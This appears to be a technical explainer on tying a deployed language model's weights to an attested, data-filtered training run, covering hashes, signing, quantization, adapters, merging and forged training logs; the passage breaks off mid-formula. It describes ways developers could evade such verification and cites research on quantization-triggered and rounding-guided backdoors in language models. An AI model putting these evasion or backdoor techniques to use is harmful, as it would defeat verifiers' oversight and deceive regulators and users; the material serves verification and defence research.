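# Linking a deployed AI model's weights to a training run attested as filtered

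## What a filtering attestation covers and what it leaves open

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first phase of training on a corpus of mostly web text. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model computes. Some developers first remove hazardous documents from the corpus, such as papers on making a virus more transmissible, and then tell customers, regulators or the public that they have done so. A filtering attestation is evidence for that statement. It is a signed record, made by hardware or backed by a cryptographic proof, that a particular filter processed a particular corpus and that a particular training run used the result. However, the developer chooses which weights to deploy, and the attestation does not show that they came from that run.

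### Why developers filter, and what they publish about it

The case for filtering is largely that the alternatives are weak. A developer can train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, or try to remove knowledge from it, but clever prompts or a little further training often bring the capability back. Knowledge that the model never acquired is harder to recover. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested filtering on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters (weights), using medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. When they removed whole medical documents, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth of the compute. When they removed individual medical tokens (words or pieces of words), it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one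 seven-thousandth of the compute. Performance on biology, the most closely related subject, fell slightly.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities, more so for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Filters make mistakes, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists several other difficulties, including cost, damage to data quality and the many languages of web text. Whether a filter catches what it should is a separate question, because even a flawless link between a model and its training run proves only that the filter ran.

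Developers currently tell outsiders mostly in prose that their training data was filtered. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, is a typical example. Its safety section lists "pretraining data filtering for harmful content", which it describes as removing duplicates, sexual or otherwise unsuitable material, and personal data. Detection tailored to individual harms is still planned. A verifier, the party that checks the claim, therefore needs the filter policy itself, which is the rule that decides which documents may enter training. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), model cards, the fact sheets that developers publish with their models, often omit even the amount of data removed. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) observe in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* that developers rarely bind such claims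 cryptographically to the files they describe.

### The tools

Binding a claim to a file starts with a hash, a short string that a hash function computes from a file of any size. In the common standard SHA-256, the string is 256 bits (32 bytes) long. Changing one bit of the file changes the string beyond recognition, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same string, so a hash can identify many gigabytes of weights.

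A commitment is a published value that fixes some data. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025), it must reveal nothing about the data (hiding), and nobody must be able to open it later to different data (binding). A bare hash is binding, but it doesn't hide the data well, because anyone who guesses the data can hash the guess and compare. Practical schemes therefore add a secret random number. Commitments are useful mainly because they impose an order of events. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking training that someone else carries out, the provider posts its commitments before a random draw decides which stretches of the run the checkers will examine, so it cannot alter the evidence after the draw.

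A developer usually commits to a corpus with a Merkle tree. They hash every document, hash the hashes in pairs, and repeat until a single value, the root, remains. They can then show that a document belongs to a corpus of a billion by revealing only about thirty hashes. Showing that a document is absent is harder. If the leaves are sorted, and someone has checked the order, two neighbouring leaves can show that an exact document is missing from between them. This doesn't rule out a copy with one comma moved, because that is a different document.

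Hashes and commitments fix the identity of data, but they do not show what anyone did with it. There are two main tools for showing that.

The first is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor mode that keeps a computation's data encrypted everywhere except on the chip, so that the machine's owner can neither read the data nor interfere with the computation. A distant user cannot see whether the owner switched the mode on. Mike Bursell points out in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* that the user wanted a TEE because of distrust of the host, so the host's assurance that the program is running in one is worth nothing. Remote attestation replaces that assurance with a measurement. The chip hashes the contents of the protected memory and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, for example Intel, AMD or Nvidia. An attestation service, which the user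 may run, then checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one. The user learns which bytes ran, but somebody has to have read the code to know what they do. The scheme also assumes that nobody has broken into the chip.

The other tool, a zero-knowledge proof, needs no special hardware. Balan and colleagues set out three conditions for such a proof: an honest prover can always convince a verifier of a true statement, no prover can convince the verifier of a false one, and the exchange reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. A developer could in principle prove that weights matching one commitment came from a stated training procedure on data matching another, without disclosing the weights or the data. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, judge such proofs of training usually too slow to be practical, and cite one system that takes just under a second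 per update for a model of 10 million parameters. Large models have thousands of times as many parameters, and a training run makes a great many updates. In 2025 Balan and colleagues knew of no implementation that covered the whole path from raw data to a model's answer.

A TEE and a zero-knowledge proof both show that a specific computation, run on inputs with specific hashes, produced an output with a specific hash. Neither shows anything about a file with a different hash.

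### The claim to be proved

What, then, should the verifier want to see proved? Call the starting weights W₀. They are usually random numbers from a recorded seed. Training proceeds in stages: pretraining, then perhaps a shorter phase on selected data, then fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and so on up to stage k. Stage i takes the weights from the stage before it, together with its own inputs Dᵢ, and applies a procedure Tᵢ that includes the code, the settings and the random seeds. If P is the filter policy, the full claim has three clauses:

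- Wᵢ = Tᵢ(Wᵢ₋₁, Dᵢ) for every stage i from 1 to k
- P(x) = pass for every input x in every Dᵢ
- the deployed weights are Wₖ

The claim is that the deployed weights result from applying stages 1 to k to known starting weights, and that every input to every stage satisfied the filter policy.

The word "known" in that sentence matters because a developer may start from someone else's finished model, in which case W₀ already carries whatever that model learned. "Every" matters because modern pipelines also have inputs that are not documents, such as teacher models. After pretraining, Beam's developer trained two further models, one for general capability and one for safety, and used both as teachers for the final model. The filtering section of the *Beam Model Technical Report* covers the pretraining corpus. A rule about documents does not define what it would mean for a teacher model to pass,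 so the policy has to address that case explicitly.

The claim should also cover the training code. In one variant of Rathi and Radford's method, hazardous tokens stay in the model's input, but the training loss excludes the model's predictions of them. A list of the training documents would therefore look unfiltered, and only the code would show that filtering took place.

### Two models, four ways to be wrong

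Suppose a developer owns two models with the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement and number of weights. It trained model F on the filtered corpus and model U on the full corpus. The models have the same file size, load in the same software and cost the same to run. The developer holds a genuine record of F's training and tells the public they are using F. For the public to be using a filtered model, four things must be true, and any one of them can be false even if the other three are true.

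1. The filter ran on this corpus. Perhaps the developer used last year's shorter list of forbidden terms, or ran the filter over the English text and forgot the rest.
2. The run used only that corpus. Perhaps the training program also read from a second folder, which the filter never touched.
3. Nothing unfiltered entered afterwards. Perhaps the developer pretrained F as described, then trained it further on a collection of virology papers to improve its science scores.
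4. These are the weights in use. Perhaps F is exactly what the developer says it is and sits on a disk, while U answers the public's questions.

The four differ a good deal in difficulty. Checking the filter probably takes the least work, since a verifier with access to the committed corpus can rerun the filter on it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites a filtering pipeline that used less than 1% as much compute as the training that followed.

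Showing that the run used nothing else is harder, because the developer has to account for every batch of data from the first update to the last. Liu and Sharma use the term "exclusion attack" for a trainer's false claim to have withheld a sample. Their system, which records each update in a chain, protects against this attack only when the verifier can see both the model and the training data, which many developers will not want to show anyone.

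Later training and substitution both happen after the attested run has ended, so no improvement to the filter or to the record of the run can rule them out.

### Why a developer would own both models

The example matters because developers have a good reason to keep a filtered and an unfiltered model side by side. Much hazardous knowledge is dual-use. Virology, for example, can help people make both weapons and vaccines. Rathi and Radford therefore suggest that developers of closed models could offer a filtered version to the general public and a fully capable one to trusted users. They add that a developer could create the capable version by training the dual-use material back into the filtered model instead of starting from scratch.

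Their evidence that this would take little training is somewhat indirect. In models of up to 521 million parameters, they varied when filtering began and found that delaying it by 40% of the run made it roughly ten times less effective. That shows how much early data matters, but it does not measure how much training is needed to add the material at the end. Their simulated attacks are more direct evidence, since an attacker who trains a filtered model on medical text is doing what the developer would do. In those attacks, larger models needed less such training, as a share of their pretraining, to match an unfiltered model.

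If developers do work this way, the verifier's task gets harder, because U would descend from F. The record of F's training would also be a true record of U's early history, so the developer could present it alongside U without falsifying anything. The verifier could tell F and U apart only with evidence about what happened after the attested run.

Versions of the two-model idea have appeared in earlier work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes giving vetted users a model with a dangerous capability through a separate, secured endpoint while everyone else gets a model without it. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) says separate models are highly robust because the public one does not contain the forbidden knowledge, but considers the approach impractical once a provider has to maintain dozens of variants.

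Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, agree on both counts and offer a substitute. They add a small module to a single network for each sensitive domain, and steer what the network learns about that domain towards its module. With the module switched off, the network behaves much like a model that never saw the data. In their setting with five levels of access, this took a fifth as much training as five filtered models. It also makes verification harder, because F and U become one file with one hash and differ only in how a switch is set when the model is used. Strictly, such a file fails the claim under any setting, since hazardous documents went into its training. A verifier prepared to accept it anyway would need evidence about the switch.

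Existing commercial models partly match the example. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public Fable and the restricted Mythos are the same underlying model, and differ in that Fable has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes a closer match, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which is a variant of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned for security work and reserved for vetted defenders. OpenAI also has a specialised life-sciences model, which *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* describes as available to eligible organisations worldwide since September 2026. OpenAI therefore already runs public and restricted models with different training, though it does not present the difference as one of filtered pretraining in either case. In research, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues released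 both filtered and unfiltered models with *Deep Ignorance* (2025), all with 6.9 billion parameters, identical architecture and closely similar names.

### Who might cheat, and who might just slip

The usual worry about models behind an opaque interface is that a provider will serve a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for. Balan and colleagues point out that the customer may find the drop in quality hard to notice. Serving U in place of F doesn't save money in the same way, because the two cost the same to run. The developer saves by maintaining only one model, which avoids a second training effort and a second set of servers that may stand half idle. A developer that has promised both but wants to pay for one will be tempted to keep U, which can do everything, and rely on refusals to limit what the public can do with it.

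Capability is a separate motive, because F is a little worse at subjects close to the filtered one. That may matter to a developer whose customers compare models on biology questions. Haste is perhaps the most ordinary motive. The filtered run may finish late, or a fault may turn up days before launch when the quickest repair uses unfiltered data.

An employee with access to the stored models could also replace one file with another while management signs its statements in good faith. Verification schemes differ in whether they allow for this. *OVIG* assumes that participants are economically rational and maximise their expected payoff, which may not be true of a saboteur. Liu and Sharma assume a malicious trainer who controls the training script, data pipeline, memory and storage, a description that largely fits a well-placed insider.

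A developer may also deploy the wrong weights by mistake, since it accumulates hundreds of checkpoints (saved copies of the weights at moments during training) with names that differ by a suffix. Tan and colleagues propose attaching every claim about training to the hash of the exact file, not to its name or version tag, and refusing to deploy a file whose hash does not match. This takes little effort and would catch most of these mistakes. An honest developer would want this check, but it offers little protection against a dishonest one, who can publish F's hash and run U. To detect that, the verifier needs a measurement of the running model from something the developer does not control.

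## When two sets of weights count as the same model

A trustworthy hash of the running model will often differ from the hash in the training record even when the developer is honest, because developers routinely alter weights between the end of training and deployment. They convert the files to another format, round the numbers to save memory, or add small components that they trained separately. Only some of these changes bring in new training data, and comparing hashes doesn't reliably identify them, because the hash changes in several harmless cases and stays the same in some harmful ones. The verifier therefore needs a definition of "the same model" based on the data used to train it.

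### Three notions of sameness

Two sets of weights are bit-identical when every bit matches. Anything an attestation establishes about the data behind one set then also holds for the other, because the two sets do not differ in any way that could reflect training on other data.

Transformation identity is looser. It holds when the deployed weights verifiably result from applying a declared procedure to the attested weights. The verifier can repeat the procedure, or trusted hardware can attest it, as in PAL*M (described in a later section). The procedure adds one more stage to the full claim, Wₖ₊₁ = Tₖ₊₁(Wₖ, Dₖ₊₁). If Dₖ₊₁ is empty, the verifier can conclude as much about training data as with bit identity. Otherwise, the filter policy must also cover Dₖ₊₁.

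Behavioural similarity means that two models give similar answers on some set of tests, and it supports no firm conclusion about their training data. The filtered model F and the unfiltered model U would answer most questions about tax law alike, and U might refuse the virology questions that would otherwise reveal the difference between them. Behavioural tests can provide evidence that one model descends from another, but a descendant of F may since have been trained on any amount of unfiltered data.

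Neither behavioural similarity nor transformation identity implies the other. Two unrelated models can behave alike, and a model can behave quite differently after a transformation that adds no data.

### Hashing a model that fills many files

A large model is a folder containing the weights, usually split across several files, along with a configuration file and a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. If the developer signs each file separately, users have many signatures to check and may end up with files that don't belong together. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, therefore recommends signing a single manifest that lists every file with its hash. For very large files, it suggests hashing portions separately so that many processors can share the work.

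Maruseac, in *Add in-toto format as hash of shard hashes*, gives the steps for an early, experimental version of the OpenSSF Model Signing software, an open-source tool for this purpose:

1. Cut every file into shards of a fixed length (apparently a million bytes in the examples) and hash each shard.
2. Sort the hashes by file name, and within a file by starting position.
3. Join the sorted hashes end to end and hash the result with SHA-256, which gives one root for the whole model.

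A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each fills 140 gigabytes, or 140,000 one-megabyte shards. The shards' hashes total about 4.5 megabytes. If someone alters a weight, comparing the hashes shows which shard it is in.

The sorting matters because two computers may list the same folder in different orders, and joining the same hashes in a different order gives a different root. Changing the shard length also changes the root. The developer and verifier must also agree on which files to hash. For example, IBM's instructions for checking its Granite models exclude two items left by version-control software. For questions about training data, it makes sense to hash the weights separately from the other files, since otherwise correcting a typo in the documentation would make the same weights count as a new model.

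### What a signature on a model proves

The Model Signing project provides a tool for signing such manifests. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the publisher signs the list of files and hashes with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this publisher signed exactly these bytes. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, Sigstore's announcement of the tool's first full version, reports that a publisher can also sign with a short-lived certificate tied to an identity. The signature then goes into a transparency log, a public record in which later deletions can be detected. This makes it harder for a rogue employee to release a model in the company's name unnoticed. Since March 2025, Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue, CoSAI reports.

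A model signature doesn't show how the publisher trained the model. A developer can sign F and U with the same key, and both signatures will be valid. CoSAI separates integrity claims (this identity vouches for a model with this hash) from provenance claims (this identity says the model came from this process with these inputs). A model signature is an integrity claim. Maruseac and colleagues list training-data sources among the details they hope to add to the format later. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), which presents a design for recording a model's whole history, says that Model Signing would need additional mechanisms to track lineage.

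A signed provenance claim wouldn't settle the matter either. Under the approach CoSAI recommends, users decide which signers to trust and withdraw that trust if a claim turns out to be false. That may work well between businesses that deal with each other for years, but it is less useful to a regulator who suspects the signer.

Signatures give every other piece of evidence something fixed to refer to. In *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, ralphbean, a participant in the project's public discussions, sketches a layout in which the publisher's signature, a record of how the publisher built the model and a customer's test results are separate signed statements about one root hash. An attestation of a filtered run could be another such statement. CoSAI advises signing as soon as the files exist, because an insider could alter the model between the end of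 training and publication.

### Rounding changes every hash and adds no data

Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits. Quantization reduces the memory a model needs by rounding its weights to fit in fewer bits, often 8 or 4. Several popular methods divide the weights into blocks, scale each block by its largest value, and round every weight to the nearest of a small set of permitted values (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024, *Exploiting LLM Quantization*).

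A block of four weights might be stored as whole numbers from −7 to 7, which fit in 4 bits each. If the largest weight is 0.70, one step is 0.70 / 7 = 0.10.

| Attested weight | Divided by 0.10 | Stored as | Value when used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 |
| −0.33 | −3.3 | −3 | −0.30 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.46 | 4.6 | 5 | 0.50 |

The original block takes up eight bytes. The new one takes up four, two for the whole numbers and two for the step size. The files differ in length and content, so their hashes differ. In a full model, the hash changes for every shard that holds rounded weights. But anyone who has the four original numbers and the rule can produce the new file without seeing any training documents. A verifier with access to the attested weights can therefore apply the rule, hash the result and compare that hash with the deployed file's. A match establishes transformation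 identity, and the check takes one pass over the weights.

The check works in one direction only. The weights 0.70, −0.27, 0.08 and 0.54 also round to 7, −3, 1 and 5, and *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) proves that models which round to the same file can still behave differently before rounding. A developer who serves unrounded weights therefore shows very little by demonstrating that they round to the same 4-bit file as F. The developer could have trained F further on unfiltered documents while keeping each weight inside its rounding interval, which for the second weight is between −0.35 and −0.25. The verifier should transform the attested weights and compare the result with the weights in use. Rounding both sets before comparing them would erase any changes made within those intervals.

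If the developer serves the 4-bit file itself and that file matches the rounded F, it doesn't matter which model they rounded, because the bits are the same.

The declared rule also has to be complete. A developer who can choose whether to round a weight of 0.46 down to 0.4 or up to 0.5 has one bit of freedom for that weight, and billions of bits across a model. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that controlling only the direction of rounding can give a finished model a hidden response to a chosen trigger, with nearly complete success in most of its tests. "We quantized it to 4 bits" is therefore too vague a declaration. It should name the software and version, the block size and the rounding rule. Some methods also decide how to round by running a small set of examples, called calibration data, through the model.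 The filter policy should apply to this data as it does to any other input.

### The same data can produce different behaviour

Rounding adds no data, but it can bring out knowledge that a developer thought they had removed. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested models after unlearning, which is further training meant to erase particular knowledge. Unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general usefulness left an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding to 4 bits.

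This happens because unlearning of this kind moves each weight only slightly, perhaps from 0.46 to 0.48, and in the small example both values round to 0.50. More generally, *QUAIL* (2026) explains that a change smaller than half a rounding step may well leave a weight in the same rounding interval. If that happens to enough weights, rounding more or less restores the model from before the unlearning. Newer unlearning methods hold up better under rounding. In tests of *KUDA* (2026), hazardous knowledge stayed removed after rounding to both 8 and 4 bits, and *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) also reports less recovery of forgotten knowledge.

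Rounding can restore only what earlier training put into the weights, and F, the filtered model, never learned the filtered material. Its clean lineage therefore still holds after rounding, though a clean test result may not.

A developer can also produce such a reversal on purpose. Egashira and colleagues showed that someone can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision but badly once a user quantizes it with common methods. Later work extended this result to other quantization methods, including the widely used GGUF format in *Mind the Gap* (2025). *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) develops another technique. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) found the same for pruning, which removes less important weights. *All-in-One* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) presents single models whose behaviour changes after quantization, pruning or merging.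 The unwanted behaviour appeared in 137 of 156 combinations of model, scenario and transformation, though the paper counted any combination where it appeared in at least 20% of responses.

These findings are consistent with the claim that rounding adds no data. The hidden behaviour came from training before the rounding, and a complete record of the lineage would contain that training and its inputs. But a safety test on the full-precision weights is weak evidence about the rounded ones if the developer may have trained the model to behave differently after rounding, so Zhan and colleagues and Dardini and colleagues urge testing the model in the form that people will use. Dardini and colleagues also report that the effect varied with the quantization scheme and the type of model, not only with the number of bits, so a test of one 4-bit version doesn't establish how another will behave.

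### Harder cases

Quantization is the most common reason an honest developer's hash stops matching, but probably not the most troublesome. The table compares it with seven other changes.

| Change | Does the hash of the original weights still match? | Can new training information enter? |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion between file formats | No | No, if every number survives exactly |
| Quantization | No | Only through calibration data or a free choice of rounding |
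| Pruning | No | Only through calibration data or a free choice of what to remove |
| Folding in a low-rank adapter | No | Yes, whatever the adapter learned |
| Adapter loaded at run time | Yes | Yes, whatever the adapter learned |
| Merging with another model | No | Yes, from every model in the merge |
| Router over several models | Yes, for each model on its own | Yes, from any model the router can reach |
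| Weights that change after deployment | Only until the first update | Yes, with every update |

File formats arrange the same numbers differently and add different headers, so the same weights can produce different file hashes. A verifier can avoid this problem by hashing the name, shape, number type and values of each array in a fixed order. This hash stays the same after any exact conversion between formats. Some older formats can also carry code that runs when someone loads the file, and that code could alter the weights after the hash check. Tan and colleagues propose that the deployment check refuse these formats.

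Pruning is like quantization for this purpose. The software scores the weights or layers and deletes those with the lowest scores. Some scoring methods use calibration data. If the rule is fixed and any calibration data is known, the verifier can repeat the step.

A low-rank adapter reduces the number of values trained during fine-tuning. Instead of changing a whole matrix of weights W, the developer trains two thin matrices, B and A, and uses W + BA in place of W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 16 (the width of the thin matrices) requires training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The developer can fold the adapter in by computing W + BA once and saving the result. This addition uses no training data, but the adapter may have been trained on any data, and the combined file has the same size and structure as the original. The verifier therefore needs a training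 record for the adapter as well as for W.

Many servers don't fold the adapter into the base weights but keep it in a separate file and apply it while the model runs. The base weights then match the attested hash, and a verifier who checks only those weights will approve a model that has had further training. This may be the easiest way to defeat a careless check, and it needn't involve deceit, since serving one base model with many customers' adapters is common practice. The measurement therefore has to cover everything the server loads.

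Merging averages the weights of two or more models. Zhan and colleagues give the simplest case, in which two developers fine-tune the same starting model θ₀ and produce changes Δ₁ and Δ₂. The merged model is

θ₀ + αΔ₁ + (1 − α)Δ₂

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the mix. If the first developer used only filtered data and the second did not, then even at α = 0.9 the merged model contains a tenth of the second developer's change. A small share doesn't make the claim nearly true, because the claim covers every input. The verifier can repeat the arithmetic, but needs a full lineage for both parents.

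A router is a program that sends each request to one of several models, for example easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one. A deployment that uses a router has no single set of weights to identify. A developer could truthfully attest F and run it while the router sends most biology questions to U. The verifier therefore needs either a hash and a lineage for every model the router can use, or evidence of which model produced each answer. Some single models also route internally between parts of their own weights, but one hash covers all of those parts.

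Finally, the weights may change after deployment. In the lifecycle that Spoczynski and colleagues describe, user data is added to the training set and then used to update the model. Each update is then a new stage whose inputs include users' conversations, which nobody had filtered at the time of the original run. Their design requires an authenticated record for every transformation. The verifier also needs a date for each hash, because a match in March doesn't show that the model has the same weights in June.

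### Hard and soft bindings

Media provenance already has terms for these distinctions. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) writes the standard that cameras and editing programs use to attach a signed history to a picture or video. C2PA's *Content Credentials* defines a hard binding as one or more cryptographic hashes that uniquely identify a file or a portion of it. A soft binding is a less exact identifier that survives alteration, such as a fingerprint computed from the content or an invisible watermark. A standard record must contain a hard binding because, according to older draft guidance from C2PA, soft bindings are open to collision attacks, in which different content produces the same identifier.

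The standard, C2PA (2025), also names the ways a source can relate to an altered file. Parents are direct predecessors, components form part of the new work, and inputs helped to make it. A quantized model would have the full-precision model as its parent and the calibration data as an input, while a merged model would have its source models as components. The prepared models show that a verifier can't assume quantization preserves a model's meaning, even though it resembles re-encoding a video, which C2PA treats as a change that does preserve meaning.

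In these terms, bit identity is a hard binding between an attestation and a model. Transformation identity is a chain of hard bindings. It consists of a hash of the weights before the step, a hash of the weights after it, and evidence that the declared procedure produced the second set from the first. Behavioural similarity can provide only a soft binding.

Soft bindings for models already exist. An owner can edit a model so that it gives a prearranged reply to a secret prompt, and later use the prompt to recognise copies. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) compares five ways of planting such a fingerprint in a model of 9 billion parameters. The best had a success rate of 98% before any modification, 92% after rounding the weights to 4 bits, 83% after fine-tuning on a general set of instructions, and 11% after pruning 40% of the weights. A fingerprint that survives fine-tuning helps an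 owner find stolen copies, but this is a drawback for a filtering claim, because the fingerprint would also survive much of the later training that the verifier wants to rule out.

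## Why finished weights do not reveal which data produced them

Suppose the verifier holds an exact copy of the weights in use. The copy still does not show whether hazardous documents went into training. The argument for this has three steps:

1. Different training data can lead to the same weights, or to weights too close to tell apart.
2. A developer who already has the weights can therefore write a training history that leads to them but never happened.
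3. So a training history is good evidence only if the developer fixed it before or during the run, when they could not yet tailor it to the result.

Most of the research behind the first two steps dates from 2021 to 2025 and concerns small models, often image classifiers whose owners want to show that they deleted someone's personal data, so applying this research to large language models requires some care.

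### Different data, same update

Training changes the weights in many small updates. For each update, the program takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, which gives the direction in which the weights should move to reduce the error on that example. It then averages the gradients:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient

Only the average of the examples' gradients affects the weights in a training step. If a weight is 1.00 and the learning rate is 0.1, two examples with gradients 4 and 0 have an average of 2 and move the weight to 0.80. Two examples with gradients 1 and 3 do the same, so nobody can work out from 1.00 and 0.80 which pair the developer used.

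A real model has to match on every weight at once, which is much harder. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that large batches make such a match easier. If b is the number of examples in a batch and σ² measures how much single-example updates vary, the chance that a batch's update lies further than ε from the overall mean is at most σ²/(bε²). As b grows, the updates from any two batches drawn from the same source tend toward the same mean, and so toward each other. The paper proves that, with large enough batches, two datasets with no examples in common can yield the same checkpoints to within any tolerance above zero.

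This theorem has limited relevance to filtering because it assumes that both datasets come from the same source, whereas a filter is meant to make the two corpora differ. For example, it covers replacing some virology papers with other virology papers, but not replacing them with recipes.

### Forged training histories

In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed Proof-of-Learning, in which a trainer logs the batches and checkpoints of a run. A verifier repeats some of the updates and accepts the log if the results fall within a small tolerance of the recorded checkpoints. The tolerance is necessary because rounding errors depend on the order in which numbers are added, which varies between chips and even between runs.

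Proof-of-Learning was meant to expose thieves, who have the final model but no training log. Thudi and colleagues point out that a developer under suspicion can forge a log more easily than a thief can, because the developer has the genuine log and needs to alter only the updates that used the example in question. Their method draws many random batches without that example and keeps the one whose update is closest to the recorded one. On LeNet-5, a digit recogniser with about 62,000 parameters, it came within about 10⁻⁶ of the recorded weights with batches of 1,000 images. Thudi and colleagues concluded that an auditor has to examine the training process, since neither the weights nor a log of checkpoints can prove that an example was absent.

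*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) uses forged training logs to dispute membership inference tests, which estimate from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. If a regulator used such a test to show that a developer had trained on a particular paper, the developer could deny it with a forged log that omits the paper. Kong and colleagues produced valid forgeries for at least 98.8% of the examples in one standard image dataset and 87.8% in another, using models of 61,700 to 5.75 million parameters. They could not forge logs omitting outliers, because no remaining example moves the weights in a similar direction. A virology paper may well be an outlier once the filter has removed the rest of virology, so forging could be hardest in the case that matters here.

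Later work disputed how good the forgeries were. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gave conditions under which no other data could have produced a given update exactly, and a verifier can check these conditions efficiently. Every checkpoint it sampled met them, including some that earlier methods would have classed as forgeable. The disagreement was partly due to different definitions of forgery. *zkUnlearner* (2025) calls a perfect match exact forgery and a near match approximate forgery, and the earlier papers had achieved only approximate forgery.

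A near match passes only if its error is within what the verifier tolerates. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared the error of forged updates with the error of honest recomputation on four models with 1,601 to 5.7 million parameters. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, honest recomputation was off by at most about 10⁻⁶. Forgeries that replaced a whole batch were off by at least 10,000 times the largest honest error, so a verifier who has measured the honest error would catch them easily.

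The gap was much smaller in bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format, where replacing one example in a batch of 100 sometimes gave an error no larger than the noise. Developers of large language models commonly train in bfloat16 with large batches, so the least reassuring result is probably the most relevant. Setting the tolerance is also difficult. On one type of graphics chip, honest repeats of a run differed by about 10⁻⁸, but repeating a run from another type could give a difference of 10⁻⁶. A verifier who sets the limit at 10⁻⁸ may therefore reject an honest developer, but loosening it makes forgery easier.

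Exact forgeries would avoid the problem of tolerance. Suliman and colleagues proved that they can exist for simple networks with large enough batches, but the solutions are arbitrary numbers, and the researchers know of no efficient way to find one that is also a valid image. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) shows that, under mild assumptions, the share of possible data that matches a gradient to within ε shrinks like ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of values in a data point and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r were 100, a tolerance ten times tighter would shrink the bound by a factor of 10⁵⁰. A forger would therefore need very unusual data, which statistical tests might detect.

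On balance, it looks hard to get an edited log of this kind past a careful verifier, at least for models of up to about 6 million parameters (the largest in these forging experiments), but there are easier ways to cheat.

### Calling the finished weights the starting weights

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, mention that a developer can forge a training run without matching gradients by declaring that the run started from the finished weights, W₀ = W\*.

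In the running example, the developer trains U on the full corpus, then presents U's weights as the "random" starting point of a run on the filtered corpus. The developer sets the learning rate for that run so low that the weights hardly change. Every update in the log is real, and a verifier who repeats any of them gets the logged result. The low learning rate might arouse suspicion, and so might starting weights that already work as a model.

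A subtler version removes the first of these clues. The developer trains on virology papers, calls the result W₀, and then actually trains on the filtered corpus at a normal learning rate. The log of this second stage is accurate, but it omits the virology training that came before. Statistical tests of whether W₀ looks random offer limited protection because, as Choi and colleagues note, they are loose enough for an attacker to exploit.

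In a "gluing" attack, the developer starts the log with honest checkpoints from one run, then switches to checkpoints from another. The second run may have used undisclosed data before the join. The join shows up as an unusually large jump in the weights. The developer can hide the jump by inserting blends of the two models as extra checkpoints, but the memorization test described below exposes these blends, which no training produced.

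### Proof-of-Training-Data

Choi and colleagues use the term Proof-of-Training-Data for any protocol that would rule out all such deceptions. A developer trains on dataset D\* with settings M\* and obtains weights W\* and a witness J\*, which is supporting evidence such as the saved checkpoints. The protocol is valid if two things hold:

- When the developer reports D\*, M\* and J\* truthfully, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − δ₁.
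- When a developer with any feasible amount of computing power reports a different dataset D for the same W\*, with whatever settings and witness they like, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − δ₂.

Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be far below one half. They are not zero because hardware noise can make an honest run look wrong and because the verifier checks only a sample.

Such a protocol has to satisfy two conditions. Uniqueness means that the developer cannot find a second dataset that would lead to W\* through a valid series of checkpoints. Faithfulness means that the verifier can detect checkpoints that could not have come from training on the declared data. Repeating parts of the run tests only faithfulness, so it cannot catch a developer who starts the run from the final weights (W₀ = W\*), because every update in that run is real.

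The definition is stricter than the one for Proof-of-Learning, which only has to resist attackers who spend less on computing than the original run cost. That is enough against a model thief, who gains nothing by spending more, but a developer with something to hide might be willing to pay for a second training run to cover up the first.

### Committing to the start and the order of the data

To secure uniqueness, Choi and colleagues take the choice of starting weights and data order away from the developer. Both come from a seed computed from the dataset itself:

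s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

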